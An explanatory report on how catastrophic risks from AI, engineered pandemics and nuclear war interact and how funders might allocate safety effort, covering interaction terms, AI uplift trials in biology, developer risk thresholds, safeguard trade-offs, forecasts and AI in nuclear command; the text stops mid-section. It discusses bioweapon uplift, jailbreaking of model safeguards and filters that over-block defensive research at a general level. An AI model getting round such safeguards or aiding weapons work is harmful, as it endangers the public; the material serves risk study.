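# Allocating safety effort when catastrophic risks interact

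## What does it mean for catastrophic risks to interact?

A global catastrophe is an event that severely harms people across much of the world. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Much of the research on both concerns three human-made dangers: nuclear war, pandemics (especially those caused by engineered pathogens), and, the newest, loss of control over AI. Loss of control means harm by AI systems acting against human intentions, as opposed to misuse, which is harm by people using AI. According to *Global systemic risk*, an overview by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, researchers typically study such dangers separately, although the society exposed to all of them is highly interconnected.

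Estimates of how likely these catastrophes are rest on judgement. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) rely mainly on figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley use his 5% chance of a full-scale war, which is much higher than his estimate of about 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. No such event has happened, so there is no long-run frequency to check the estimates against.

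### Ranking the risks, and adding them up

The usual way to choose between these dangers is to ask how much risk a dollar removes from each. *The Precipice* breaks this down into importance, tractability and neglectedness, which together give the cost-effectiveness of the next dollar. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), instead compares rough costs per life saved, counting only people now alive: $375 for preventing AI catastrophe, $1,000 for biological risk, $1,250 for nuclear war and $4,500 for global health work such as handing out bednets.

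Other posts use other units. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests that funders should readily pay about $5.4 million to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses forecasts from a tournament to estimate what a 1% relative cut in each catastrophic risk is worth to the US government. Over the period to 2100, the estimates are $11.0 billion for nuclear war, $5.9 billion for AI and $5.0 billion for biological risks. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

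Adding up the rows of a list like this assumes that no two entries count the same loss, that the chance of each catastrophe doesn't depend on the others, and that a project removes the same amount of risk whatever else anyone funds. When the rows are shares of total existential risk, the comparison also treats the risks as equally severe and differing only in probability, as the EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains. That is usually reasonable, since most existential catastrophes would mean losing nearly everything.

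Ord recognizes that the risks can affect each other. He writes at length about risk factors, which raise the chance or severity of a catastrophe without being catastrophes themselves, but it is hard to include them in the ranking. *A critique of The Precipice* imagines two people arguing over priorities. One puts AI first because its raw probability is highest, while the other puts nuclear war first, partly because a nuclear exchange could leave humanity more vulnerable to everything else. The critique finds no non-arbitrary way in Ord's chapter to settle the argument. Part of the difficulty is that "interact" covers at least five different relations, which call for different corrections.

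### Five relations between risks

Overlap is the simplest interaction. Ord's three figures sum to 18%, but Shulman and Thornley, who assume that the risks are independent, arrive at 17%. The difference comes from futures in which two of the disasters would each have been enough to cause extinction. Adding the figures counts those futures twice, although humanity can go extinct only once. To correct for this, one multiplies the chances of escaping each danger and subtracts the result from 1. The correction is small at these levels, and the philosopher Elga, discussing his own work on the effect, agreed that it makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. It also applies less neatly to catastrophes that people survive. Humanity could live through two disasters that each kill a tenth of the population, and both would do harm. The expected number of such disasters is the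 sum of their probabilities, even if they depend on each other, while the chance of suffering at least one is lower than that sum.

Risks also interact when one event makes another more likely. Gill and Malamud (2016), in *Hazard interactions and interaction networks (cascades) within multi-hazard methodologies*, warn that ignoring such links could distort management priorities, and they distinguish a hazard that triggers another from one that only raises another's probability. One event can make another more likely by disabling a safeguard. The EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* gives an example from Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the congestion ruled out the normal precaution of separate routes for taxiing and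 take-off. Preventing the attack would have prevented the collision too, but an assessment of airport security that counted only deaths from terrorism would have missed that benefit.

One event can also make another worse without making it more likely, an effect that even accurate probabilities for each event would not capture. When COVID-19 spread, many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia were already facing one of the worst locust outbreaks in decades. The pandemic didn't cause the outbreak, but lockdowns kept workers from moving. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), argues that the two together strained food supplies far more than either might have done alone. It doesn't measure the combined effect, so the case illustrates the mechanism but is little guide to its size.

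Risks can also share a common cause, a condition that raises several of them at once. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these "common stresses" from domino effects, in which one crisis sets off the next, and from feedbacks that run in both directions. Rivalry between great powers is a plausible common cause, since it could make nuclear war more likely and also push AI developers to cut corners. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a technical version, in which essential institutions all depend on the same AI models or infrastructure and so may fail together.

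Disasters can cluster either because they share a cause or because one triggers another, so the two cases are easy to confuse. Preventing a disaster that would trigger a second one also protects against the second, but when two disasters share a cause, preventing one does nothing for the other unless the work addresses that cause.

If the probability of each risk stays fixed, stronger clustering makes it less likely that at least one disaster happens and more likely that both do. For example, if two risks of 10% each are independent, there is a 19% chance of at least one disaster and a 1% chance of both. If they always occur together, each of those chances is 10%. Whether clustering is better depends on how much worse two disasters are than one.

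Finally, a development that creates one risk can lower another. Gill and Malamud allow for this with a category in which one hazard impedes another. AI is the obvious candidate, but it is unclear whether it would raise or lower other risks on balance. ALLFED classes it as a risk factor because it may heighten nuclear tensions and lower the barriers to bioweapons and cyberattacks. Yet a system that helps an attacker could also help someone design a vaccine. The EA Forum entry on total existential risk mentions a related problem with the usual practice of counting only risk. AI adds to the total because it could be misaligned, but it could also bring humanity closer to realising its potential, and the total leaves out that benefit.

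### From risks to projects

To decide which projects to fund, a funder also needs to know whether completing one changes the value of another. Two projects are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is done, and complements if each is worth more.

The interaction term measures the difference. It is the joint effect of two things minus the sum of their separate effects. For two protective measures A and B, where R stands for the risk that remains:

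joint reduction = R(neither) − R(both)

interaction term = joint reduction − [R(neither) − R(A only)] − [R(neither) − R(B only)]

A negative interaction term means the projects are substitutes, and a positive one means they are complements. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for drugs. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* (Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli, 2024) applies it to statins and blood-pressure drugs, with 27,020 participants from seven trials. The risk of a major cardiovascular event was 4.1% with neither treatment, 3.9% with one alone, 3.3% with the other alone, and 2.7% with both. The separate reductions add up to 1.0 percentage points and the joint reduction is 1.4, so the interaction term is +0.4 points. Even with that many participants, the confidence interval included zero. Nobody can run an equivalent trial on nuclear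 war, so for catastrophes the interaction term has to come from an argument about how the projects work.

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a biological catastrophe is 1% if AI gives attackers no uplift and 3% if it does, and that there is a 50% chance it does. The expected risk is then 2%. A funder can pay for an AI safeguard that prevents uplift altogether, a biological defence that halves the risk whether or not AI gives uplift, or both.

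| Projects funded | Risk without uplift | Risk with uplift | Expected risk | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1% | 3% | 2% | – |
| Safeguard only | 1% | does not arise | 1% | 1 point |
| Defence only | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% | 1 point |
| Both | 0.5% | does not arise | 0.5% | 1.5 points |

Each project alone removes one percentage point of risk. Together they remove 1.5 points rather than 2, so the interaction term is −0.5 and the projects are substitutes. The safeguard reduces risk by avoiding the 3% case in the uplift column, but the defence cuts the risk in that case to 1.5%, so avoiding it then removes less risk. The defence halves whatever risk remains, and less remains once the safeguard is in place.

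Suppose the funder will pay for any project that removes at least 0.8 points. Both projects qualify when judged separately. But the second one funded removes only 0.5 points, so the funder should pay for only one.

This happens even though AI and biology compound each other in the example, where uplift triples the biological risk. More compounding makes the substitution stronger. If uplift raised the risk to 5% instead of 3%, the safeguard alone would remove 2 percentage points, the defence alone 1.5 and both together 2.5, for an interaction term of −1. So even when two risks increase each other, work on one can make work on the other less valuable.

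The two projects can also be complements, even with the same link between AI and biological risk. Suppose that the defence halves the ordinary 1% risk but fails completely against an attacker with AI uplift. Alone, it now reduces the expected risk from 2% to only 1.75%, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. The safeguard alone still removes one point. Together they remove 1.5 points, which is more than the 1.25 points they remove separately. We therefore can't tell whether the projects are complements from the link between the risks alone, because it depends on whether the defence works in the situation that the safeguard prevents.

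In the original version, each project halves the risk and both together cut it to a quarter, so the projects don't interact on a proportional scale. They do interact on an additive scale, which measures percentage points, because whichever project comes second removes half as many points as the first. Both descriptions are correct, but budgeting requires comparing the points of risk removed per dollar, so the additive scale is the right one for that purpose. Nova and colleagues give the same advice for deciding where to allocate treatments.

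Complements are easy to find within biosecurity. The measures Shulman and Thornley recommend to the US government include wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, prototype vaccines and better protective equipment. Early detection is worth little if a country can't respond, though responding without it still does some good, only later. To use invented numbers again, detection alone might remove nothing, response alone 0.4 points, and the two together 1 point. A funder who evaluated detection by itself would reject it and lose the 0.6 points it adds to response.

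Shulman and Thornley partly avoid the problem by estimating the combined cost and effect of all their proposed measures against the three dangers. They estimate that the whole suite would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In principle, this joint estimate includes the interactions between those measures. But a government with half the money could not use it to decide which measures to drop.

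Complements also make it easy to assign too much credit. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* uses ALLFED's research as an example, since its value in a crisis depends on people listening and on someone else putting the ideas into practice. If every necessary party claims the full result, the claims add up to more than the result, so the post suggests reducing estimates in proportion to the number of people or steps that success requires. In the outbreak example, adding detection removes 0.6 points when a response is already in place, and adding a response removes 1 point when detection is already in place. Two evaluators could each report their figure honestly and together claim 1.6 points, even though detection and response together remove only 1.

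## How does AI change the risk of a biological catastrophe?

AI could change biological risk in at least three ways. It might enable more people to cause harm, because a model can teach skills and explain methods that used to take years of training. It might raise the maximum harm that experts can cause, if it helps them do things nobody could do before. And it might improve defence by speeding up work on drugs, vaccines and outbreak detection.

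Wider access mainly makes attacks with known pathogens more likely, while a higher ceiling makes the worst possible attack worse. Most published experiments and estimates concern wider access. They cover epidemics that kill hundreds of thousands or a few million people, far fewer than the 5 billion deaths that Shulman and Thornley set as the threshold for a global catastrophe, so they are only indirect evidence about the largest disasters.

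### Beginners in the laboratory and at the computer

By early 2025, AI models were beating experts on standard sets of biology test questions. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a model can score well on a test without enabling a beginner to do anything new in a laboratory.

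The research group Active Site tested this directly in the summer of 2025 and described the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and safety training but no technical guidance. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what the public could get from them.

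Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to finish. They calculate that, at the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

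The researchers also pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. The success rate on a typical task was an estimated 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is consistent with AI making no difference or even lowering the success rate, although the model gave an 86% probability that AI helped. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

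Other results suggest that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. AI seems to have helped beginners make more progress without helping more of them finish within eight weeks.

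The results are very different when the work needs only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. ("Dual-use" knowledge has both peaceful and harmful applications.) Novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate as those with the internet alone, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. The odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

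Both studies used the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the gap between their results, but the tasks were different. Raising accuracy from 5% to 17% is a large improvement, but about five answers in six are still wrong, and a laboratory project needs a long run of right decisions. It also needs manual skills that a text conversation teaches poorly. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Beginners often can't tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete, so they carry the mistake into the next step.

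The gap may also have narrowed because the laboratory trial allowed unlimited attempts over eight weeks, which gave the internet group time to find what the AI group could find faster. One result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. On one benchmark, all participants received the published paper describing the underlying method, and those with AI scored no better than those without it. The researchers suspect that the paper already supplied most of what AI would have added, although mistakes in how they ran that test make it weaker evidence.

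Both studies can therefore be right. AI made novices much better at answering hard biology questions but at most moderately better at finishing laboratory work.

### Would newer models help more?

How much AI changes the risk depends partly on why the laboratory group failed. A model that gives better advice could help beginners a lot if the group failed because its advice was bad, but wouldn't help them much if they lacked manual skill.

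Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

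But many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials as well as the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. The remaining 31 might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate of how well this group could handle the manual part, but some of them clearly lost their chance to succeed because of bad advice.

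Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They think a new trial could find more uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the models' advice, not on what people did with it. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the same size with 2026 models.

Such trials are slow. The Active Site trial took a team of four over a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a METR account by one of the people who ran it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The account proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks still track what people can do. Companies would still rely on benchmarks when deciding whether to release a particular model, with the trials as a later correction. That correction would come too late for models that companies can't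 withdraw after release.

### Are novices the right people to test?

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the trial tested the wrong people because trained users are more dangerous. A commenter suggests recruiting doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Someone with years in a laboratory already has the manual skills that most of the participants lacked, and can also recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues give this difference in experience as one reason why their results differ from demonstrations in which AI sped up the work of trained scientists, so a weak effect on beginners does not rule out a strong effect on experts.

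According to the METR account, the trial directly addressed only one kind of threat, and researchers should start piloting trials with experts now. Such trials are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the task is new research, and the work needs closer oversight. The account argues that the novice trial was still worth doing. Its result surprised most experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. It also gave future trials a baseline for how much beginners can do without AI, which people had disagreed about.

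Beginners may also be worth studying because there are so many of them. A small rise in the share of science graduates with a dangerous skill could add more capable people than a large rise among laboratory biologists with doctorates. And beginners may become more skilled over time. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on lab inexperience as protection. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people usually pick up by practice, and Jia and colleagues think the most basic kinds of misuse demand less of it than many assume.

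The objection correctly limits the reassurance we can take from the Active Site result, but it doesn't establish that AI helps experts a great deal. Experts can use AI more skillfully, but they also know more already, and only evidence about experts can show which effect is larger.

### What the developers conclude about experts

Much of that evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which would increase the number of people able to cause harm. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons, which would mainly increase the maximum harm possible.

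Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports trials of whether the model improves written work on virology protocols and catastrophic scenarios. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully viable. This is direct evidence that AI helps trained people with written work. A laboratory trial with the same biologists could turn out differently, as one did with novices.

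In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same conclusion about the thresholds for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also placed that model at CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

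The CB-1 judgement does not necessarily contradict the Active Site trial, which found no significant benefit for beginners. The judgement covers models about a year newer than those in the trial, and a person with "a basic technical background" may know more than the trial's participants did. Anthropic is also deciding which safeguards to apply, so it has reason to act before the evidence is conclusive.

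Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes mixed results from its system card. In two exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

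These results suggest that AI already saves experts a lot of time, but its poor judgement limits what they can do with that time. Whether it lets them do more than they otherwise could depends on the experts, because a team with good judgement of its own may need the model only for labour. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but doubts that the method would give advance warning of a model that crosses that threshold.

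The samples are also small. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that the decision depends mostly on exercises with human participants, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, the choice of participants could change the result.

There is evidence that trained people do look for this kind of help from AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development." In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) counts five cases, all involving scientists. The cases don't prove that anyone intended to build a weapon, or show how much Claude helped. But they strengthen the objection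 to testing only novices, since everyone Anthropic described had scientific training.

Some of the most capable potential users work for governments. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain active offensive programmes in biological and chemical weapons. A state with its own laboratories and specialists would gain little from AI that teaches beginners. AI would matter to such programmes mainly by raising the ceiling on what experts can do.

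### Better defence, and what safeguards cost it

The evidence on defence is thinner. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes substantial gains in AI drug design, including those of a new system from Isomorphic Labs, which the company attributes to proprietary data and methods. Better drug design could plausibly speed up the response to a new pathogen. But a drug must still pass clinical trials and be manufactured and distributed, so faster design might shorten the whole response only slightly. These gains are far from enough to support the hope that AI will end biological risk.

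Defence also depends on how developers restrict their models, because the same knowledge is often useful for both harmful and beneficial work. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked everything about toxins would also block research like that.

In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, although much defensive research falls into those fields. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations in fields such as biomedical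 research that apply for access. This lets some defenders keep the benefit of AI for their work, provided that the vetting can distinguish them from attackers.

An evaluation of a safeguard should therefore subtract the defensive work it prevents from the misuse it prevents. Anthropic's 85% figure measures only how often the model blocks people, so it doesn't show whether the change raised or lowered overall risk. It also matters whether a safeguard works at all. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from 2025, about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. If that were still true, the filters would be hindering honest researchers while doing little to stop anyone else.

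### What forecasters expect

None of these trials or assessments gives the probability of an epidemic, so researchers have turned to conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an event is if a stated condition holds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, has the largest set. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change in 13 scenarios for what AI could do.

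The median expert estimated the baseline risk of a biological catastrophe at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The generalists gave similar estimates.

The experts considered safeguards in a separate scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to produce a known virus. The median risk in that scenario was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards) and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

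These figures are enough to estimate an interaction, with one gap to fill.

| | No added safeguards | Both safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.3% | between 0% and 0.3% (assumed) |
| AI enables half of non-experts | 1.25% | 0.4% |

In the scenario with advanced AI, the safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points of risk. At baseline they can remove at most 0.3 points, because that is all the risk there is. The safeguards therefore remove at least 0.55 points more with the AI capability than without it, or nearly three times as much. The capability adds 0.95 points of risk without the safeguards and between 0.1 and 0.4 points with them. By either comparison, the interaction term is at least 0.55 points in size, which is larger than the entire baseline risk.

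An analyst would miss most of the safeguards' benefit by valuing them at today's level of risk, and would exaggerate the danger of AI progress by assuming nobody would respond to it. But because the 0.4% applies to both safeguards together, it doesn't help a funder who can pay for only one.

This is a measure of expert opinion and needs careful interpretation. The difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median expert's estimate of the difference. The 0.3% baseline also includes experts' expectations about AI, and possibly about safeguards, so it doesn't describe a world without either. A conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of a capability. An expert who learned that AI had reached some milestone early might conclude that AI was advancing quickly in general, and raise the estimate for that reason too.

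The condition attached to the 1.5% estimate has already been met. OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists when the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested it, which most participants in the forecast had not expected until after 2030. Taken literally, the forecast would mean the yearly risk is now five times the baseline. The Active Site trial is a reason not to take it literally, because models as good as o3 on the test gave beginners no significant advantage in completing the core laboratory tasks.

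A condition based on laboratory results would be more informative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. It makes sense for the risk to rise less than the uplift, since an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

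### A model of bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets out those other requirements explicitly. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the Active Site trial, built the model for GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI. It covers attacks by individuals or very small groups that start an epidemic, and leaves out states and larger organisations. Six quantities multiply together to give the expected deaths in a year:

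expected deaths = people × share with the skills × share not stopped × share who try × chance that an attempt starts an epidemic × deaths if it does

The first five give the chance of an epidemic. Righetti estimated the inputs from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, forecasts and interviews with experts.

In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to produce a known virus and also helps with planning. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000.

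Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI capabilities and 0.15% to 13% with them. The model supports a roughly sevenfold increase in risk better than it supports either estimate, even though the intervals overlap, because much of the uncertainty comes from inputs that are the same in both cases, such as the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic. If that input is too high, both estimates are too high by the same proportion and the ratio between them doesn't change.

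That is close to the fivefold increase in the expert survey, though the two aren't fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped Righetti run a forecasting survey. They also measure different things, since the institute counted any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, while Righetti counted only those caused by lone attackers, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths each.

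The Active Site trial suggests that mid-2025 models had not reached the capability in Righetti's scenario. The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −10 to +7 points, which excludes a rise of 10 points. The trial matches the scenario only loosely, since the participants weren't all science graduates and the trial left out parts of a real project. Even so, the 1.0% estimate assumes that AI reaches that level, and the best laboratory evidence is that in 2025 it hadn't.

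Righetti also considers a case in which AI helps discover new viruses, which is the closest the model comes to a higher ceiling. Expected deaths then rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. This increase of 36,000 is three times the 12,000 expected deaths that come from giving more people the skills and planning help. If this is even roughly right, research that measures only what beginners can do with known methods leaves out most of the expected harm.

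Suppose that the AI capabilities in the main scenario have arrived, and that a funder is considering a safeguard that would cancel their effect entirely. In the model, the safeguard would cut the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1.0% to 0.15%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. A public-health programme that halved the chance of an attempt turning into an epidemic would, on its own, cut it by 0.5 points. Doing both would cut it to 0.075%, a reduction of 0.925 points. The two are strong substitutes, because the programme adds less than 0.1 points once the safeguard is in place.

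As in the earlier invented example, they could instead be complements if the programme failed against attackers with AI. Such a failure is more likely if AI helps a skilled team make something that existing vaccines and tests don't cover than if it only gives more people access to known pathogens.

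## How does AI change the risk of nuclear war?

The main question about AI and nuclear weapons is whether AI could make the nine states that already have them more likely to use them. Research on AI and biology, by contrast, is mostly about who could make a weapon.

Nuclear-armed states try to prevent nuclear attack through second-strike deterrence, in which the ability to retaliate after an attack gives enemies a strong reason not to launch one. Deterrence becomes fragile when leaders doubt that enough of their weapons would survive or that their orders would get through, because they then have a reason to fire early in a crisis. It can also fail if leaders mistakenly believe that an attack has begun.

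Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by weakening confidence in a second strike, exposing command systems to cyberattack, causing false alarms and shortening the time leaders have to decide. Like most of the literature on the subject, Garcia's case is expert argument without data, so we have to judge each mechanism largely by whether its steps are plausible.

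### Warning and advice

Militaries already use AI systems that analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. According to Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the US, Chinese and Russian armed forces are also racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command and control. They don't publish their progress.

One worry is that the software will be wrong, because machine learning systems can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, and no military has data from a real exchange of nuclear missiles. Another worry is that people will believe the software even when it is wrong. Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement, and of commanders under pressure choosing from options that an algorithm has drawn up.

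AI might make fewer mistakes than people or older software. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) credits AI with better strategic warning but cautions that it brings new vulnerabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and cognitive limits that distort human decisions.

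A more accurate warning system could still increase the danger if people checked it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old system gives ten false alarms a decade and its operators catch 99% of them, so on average 0.1 get through. A new system gives only two, but its operators trust it more and catch only 90%, so 0.2 get through, twice as many as before. Whether anything like this would happen depends on how operators behave, which outside researchers can't observe.

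### Less time to decide

Garcia argues that AI could speed up military operations so much that leaders feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is happening. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also warns that AI may leave less time to respond.

AI doesn't shorten a ballistic missile's flight time, and if it interprets sensor data faster, leaders have more of that time to think. The argument that AI leaves leaders less time to decide is stronger for the conventional fighting that might come before a nuclear exchange, where each side has to keep up with the other. If both sides use AI to act faster, both have less time than before.

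Speed is also much less dangerous if leaders don't have to respond quickly. Kimball recommends that nuclear-armed states move away from plans that call for prompt retaliation. A government that could wait to see whether warheads had landed would be safer from rushed decisions and false alarms, whether or not AI caused them.

A government that thinks it has too little time could instead hand the launch decision to a machine. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

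### Finding hidden forces

Submarines and mobile missile launchers can survive a first strike because they are hard to find. Some analysts fear that AI could find them, or could run a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). AI might also help a country protect its own forces.

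The defender has an advantage because an attacker needs to destroy almost all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an enemy has an independent 50% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is about 0.1%. Even if the chance for each is 90%, the chance of finding all ten is only 35%. These figures are invented, and they would be misleading if a single breakthrough exposed the whole fleet, because the chances would no longer be independent.

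Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis. Exaggerated claims about AI tracking could therefore be dangerous, because leaders could panic over a capability that didn't exist.

Recent wars provide the nearest thing to evidence. In June 2025 a Ukrainian drone attack damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers at airfields across the country. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*, by Wilfred Wan of SIPRI, describes Ukraine's drones as "likely trained by AI". Kimball reports that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. The Ukrainian attack shows that a conventional operation can damage a nuclear force during a war, but it provides little evidence about tracking hidden forces, because bombers parked on an airfield are much easier to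 find than submarines.

Wan thinks this growing overlap between conventional and nuclear missions is arguably more worrying than AI inside nuclear command systems, which has received most of the attention. If so, a rule that covered only the launch decision would not address much of the problem. Neither attack led to nuclear use, which is somewhat reassuring, but two cases are weak evidence about a rare event.

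### Cyberattacks and false information

A cyberattack on command systems could undermine deterrence without destroying any weapons, because leaders who can't communicate with their forces can't retaliate. A government unaware that its systems were compromised might also enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided. A government that discovered an intrusion during a crisis might take it as preparation for an attack.

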